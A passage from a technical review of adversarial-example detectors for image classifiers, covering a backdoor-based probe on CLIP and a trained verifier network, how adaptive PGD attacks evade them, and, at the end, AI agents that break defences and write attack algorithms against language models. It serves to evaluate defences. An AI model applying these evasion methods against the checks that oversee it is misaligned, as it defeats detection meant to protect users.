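where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the random weight changes. An attacker could look for a picture that gets the wrong label and whose gradient lines up with those of clean pictures from the wrong class. This would resemble logit matching, with gradients in place of logits. It would take a lot of computation, but the detector's performance on backdoors levels off at about 250 weight samples, so the attacker might not need all 2,000.

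### A probe implanted in CLIP

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, attacked their own detector. It protects CLIP, a network that labels a picture by finding the closest caption, such as "a photo of a cat". The defender edits one layer so that adversarial inputs produce a large response in a chosen direction, then flags any input with such a response.

To design the edit, they made 1,000 adversarial ImageNet pictures and measured the average shift in the inputs to that layer. They kept the part of the shift that lay in directions where clean pictures have little activation, and gave more weight to the directions with the least. The result is the trigger direction t. They also chose an output direction y that clean pictures rarely use, and changed the layer's weight matrix W to

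W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖₂².

The response is the edited layer's output along y. With the published settings, ‖t‖₂ = 5 and ‖y‖₂ = 40, so the edit adds 8 to the response for each unit of activation along t. The detector flags a picture if its response is at least 1.93.

The edit doesn't affect the layer's input, and the response is a linear function of that input, so a defender could calculate the same response from the unedited network's activations. Li and Li had dropped a similar signal in 2016 because an attacker could easily erase it.

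The defence repairs flagged pictures by changing each pixel value by up to 4/255. Two gradient steps move the picture away from its current representation, and a third moves it towards typical clean activations. CLIP then classifies the repaired picture. Across 16 datasets, the defence raised average accuracy under 10-step PGD at 1/255 from 1.0% to 52.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1%.

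For the direct attack, Wang and colleagues used PGD to raise the classifier's loss and added a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for any response above the threshold. On ImageNet, accuracy was 39.6% with no penalty, 34.0% with β = 0.01 and 27.2% with β = 0.1. It rose to 34.7% with β = 1, probably because such a large penalty weakened the attack on the classifier. These accuracies were measured after repair, so they don't separate pictures that evaded the probe from those that the repair failed to fix.

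A stronger attack could probably push accuracy below 27.2%. This one took only ten steps, used the same β for every picture although the best value may vary, and did not account for the repair step. Much of the defence depends on the two steps that move a picture away from its current representation, since average accuracy across the 16 datasets was 22.3% without them. An attacker could search for pictures that keep their wrong label after repair, much as Chen and colleagues did when they attacked their own rejection defence.

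### Training a verifier against attacks on itself

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector against attacks that target it. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to check the classifier's predictions. The verifier started as a copy of the classifier.

The training attack uses activation signatures, which record how the classifier's later layers normally respond to each class. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select the activations, up to 256, that best distinguish genuine members of the class from adversarial examples the classifier assigns to it. They record the median and typical spread of each activation on clean pictures. From these they calculate a penalty G(u, r), which is small if the activations for picture u resemble those of clean pictures in class r and fit that class better than any other.

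To make a training example from a picture with the correct label y, they choose a wrong label r and run seven steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The attack looks for a picture u that minimises

ℓ(f(u), r) − ℓ(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r),

where f is the classifier, g is the verifier and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The first term pushes the classifier towards r, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct label. The last term makes the classifier's activations look like those of a genuine member of class r.

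The verifier learns to give these examples their correct labels, as in ordinary adversarial training. It also trains on clean pictures, with an extra loss term that keeps its probabilities on them close to the classifier's. This term is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs.

The finished detector doesn't use the signatures. It runs each picture through both networks and computes

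A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the classifier's label).

Each class has its own threshold, and about 5% of clean pictures with that predicted label exceed it. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for cats and 0.60 for ships because the verifier tends to give the label a lower probability on clean cats than on clean ships. If the verifier gives the classifier's label a probability of 0.25, then A = 0.75. The detector accepts the picture if the label is "cat" and rejects it if the label is "ship".

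### Five detectors under direct attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared the verifier with four detectors that use only the original classifier:

- The confidence detector flags a picture if the classifier's highest class probability is low.
- The energy detector flags a picture if −log Σ exp(f_j(x)), which combines all the logits, is high.
- The diagonal Mahalanobis detector measures distance from the clean data but ignores correlations between features.
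- The activation-based detector applies a logistic regression to the classifier's internal activations.

Each detector was attacked through its own score. Every test used 1,000 adversarial examples that made the classifier give a preassigned wrong label. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for 80-step PGD at 8/255, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the share of these examples that the detector accepted.

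| Detector | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.791 | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Activation-based | 0.030 | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Confidence | 0.027 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Energy | 0.019 | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis | 0.006 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The verifier's last two figures don't add up to 100%, probably because they are based on different thresholds. Its class-specific thresholds flagged 5.55% of clean pictures, slightly more than the 5% allowed in the third column.

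An AUC of 0.03 means the detector nearly always rates adversarial examples as less suspicious than clean pictures, which is much worse than guessing. Reversing the detector's rule would catch these examples, but an attacker who knew about the change could aim for a score typical of clean pictures instead of an extremely unsuspicious one.

Confidence and energy scores are especially easy to evade, because an attack that makes the classifier highly confident in the wrong label makes both scores look normal too. The Mahalanobis result contrasts sharply with the 95.8% detection rate that Lee and colleagues reported in 2018, also at 5% false positives, against a Carlini-Wagner attack not designed to evade their detector. Their version of the detector was more elaborate, so the direct attack may not explain the whole difference.

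The verifier did far better than the other four, but it still accepted more than half of the adversarial examples. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine and would probably succeed on more pictures.

The verifier's lower clean accuracy also helps the attacker. On the same clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the classifier was right 93.4% of the time and the verifier 85.7%, so on at least 7.7% of them the classifier was right and the verifier wrong. The detector rejects only 5.55% of clean pictures, so it must accept some on which the two networks disagree. An adversarial example can therefore pass even if the wrong label isn't the verifier's top-scoring one.

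### Other attacks and a different norm

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the verifier on SVHN and on STL-10, a ten-class dataset with larger images. They used three attacks it had not been trained on. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Attack on classifier and verifier | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| AutoPGD, 8/255 | 38.6% | 42.1% | 47.0% |
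| AutoAttack followed by PGD, 8/255 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 46.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner style, ℓ2 limit of 3.0 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

The first three rows are nearly identical, but this is only weak evidence that the verifier generalises to new attacks, because AutoPGD is a variant of PGD and the third attack ends with 80 steps of PGD against both networks. All three also use the same budget and norm as the training attack.

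The ℓ2 attack evaded the verifier almost completely on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, probably in part because its limit of 3.0 was so large. On these small images, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74. At the standard STL-10 size of 96 by 96 pixels, the same budget allows up to 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is much tighter there. This may explain why the verifier caught most of the ℓ2 examples on STL-10. Tests at several ℓ2 limits would help to separate the effect of the norm from that of the perturbation's size.

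### Where the verifier's robustness comes from

Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. When they trained the verifier without adversarial examples, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010, and the share of attacks it accepted rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

This makes sense because the verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and is then trained to imitate it on clean images. Without training against attacks, the two networks stay similar, and the same perturbation usually fools both. The score A(x) is then roughly 1 minus the classifier's own confidence, so the method works much like the confidence detector.

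The signatures made the verifier less robust. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the signature penalty from the training attack, AUC under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.791 to 0.832, and the share of accepted attacks fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. Without signatures, AUC was also higher on SVHN and on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet-121. Signatures and distillation both improved the verifier's clean accuracy, but distillation had little effect on AUC.

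A likely explanation is that the signature penalty weakens the training attack. It restricts the search to examples whose activations in the classifier look normal, which leaves fewer ways to fool the verifier. An attacker isn't restricted this way, because the finished detector doesn't check signatures. Weaker training examples may also interfere less with learning from clean pictures, which would explain the higher clean accuracy.

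The verifier's robustness therefore comes mainly from adversarial training, which a defender could instead apply to the classifier itself. Once clean errors, false alarms and missed attacks are counted, the classifier and verifier together handle about 31% to 42% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at 8/255. The figure is a range because it is unclear how often these failures affect the same pictures. Xiao and colleagues trained a single ResNet-18 with ReLU and PGD adversarial training, and it had 43.6% robust accuracy at almost the same perturbation budget without rejecting any pictures.

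The system with the verifier accepts and correctly labels at least 88% of clean pictures, compared with 83.5% for the single network. The comparison is approximate, because the verifier's adversarial training used just half of the training pictures, and the attacks on it had to produce a particular wrong label. Still, using a separate detector brings no clear gain in robustness. The verifier's main practical advantage is that a defender can add it to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier.

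The result is also plausible under Tramèr's theorem, since existing classifiers do much better than 31% to 42% at 4/255.

Training against attacks did not help the detectors of Hosseini and colleagues, whose only input was the logits of a vulnerable classifier. The verifier takes the image itself as input, and training can change all its layers, so it can learn features that are harder for an attacker to control.

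### Automating direct attacks

Weak testing remains common. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that it has often held back progress even on small perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated.

AI agents can now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a group of agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as simple exercises and 37% of those in real research code. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new attack algorithms against language models. The paper proposes such automated attacks as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.
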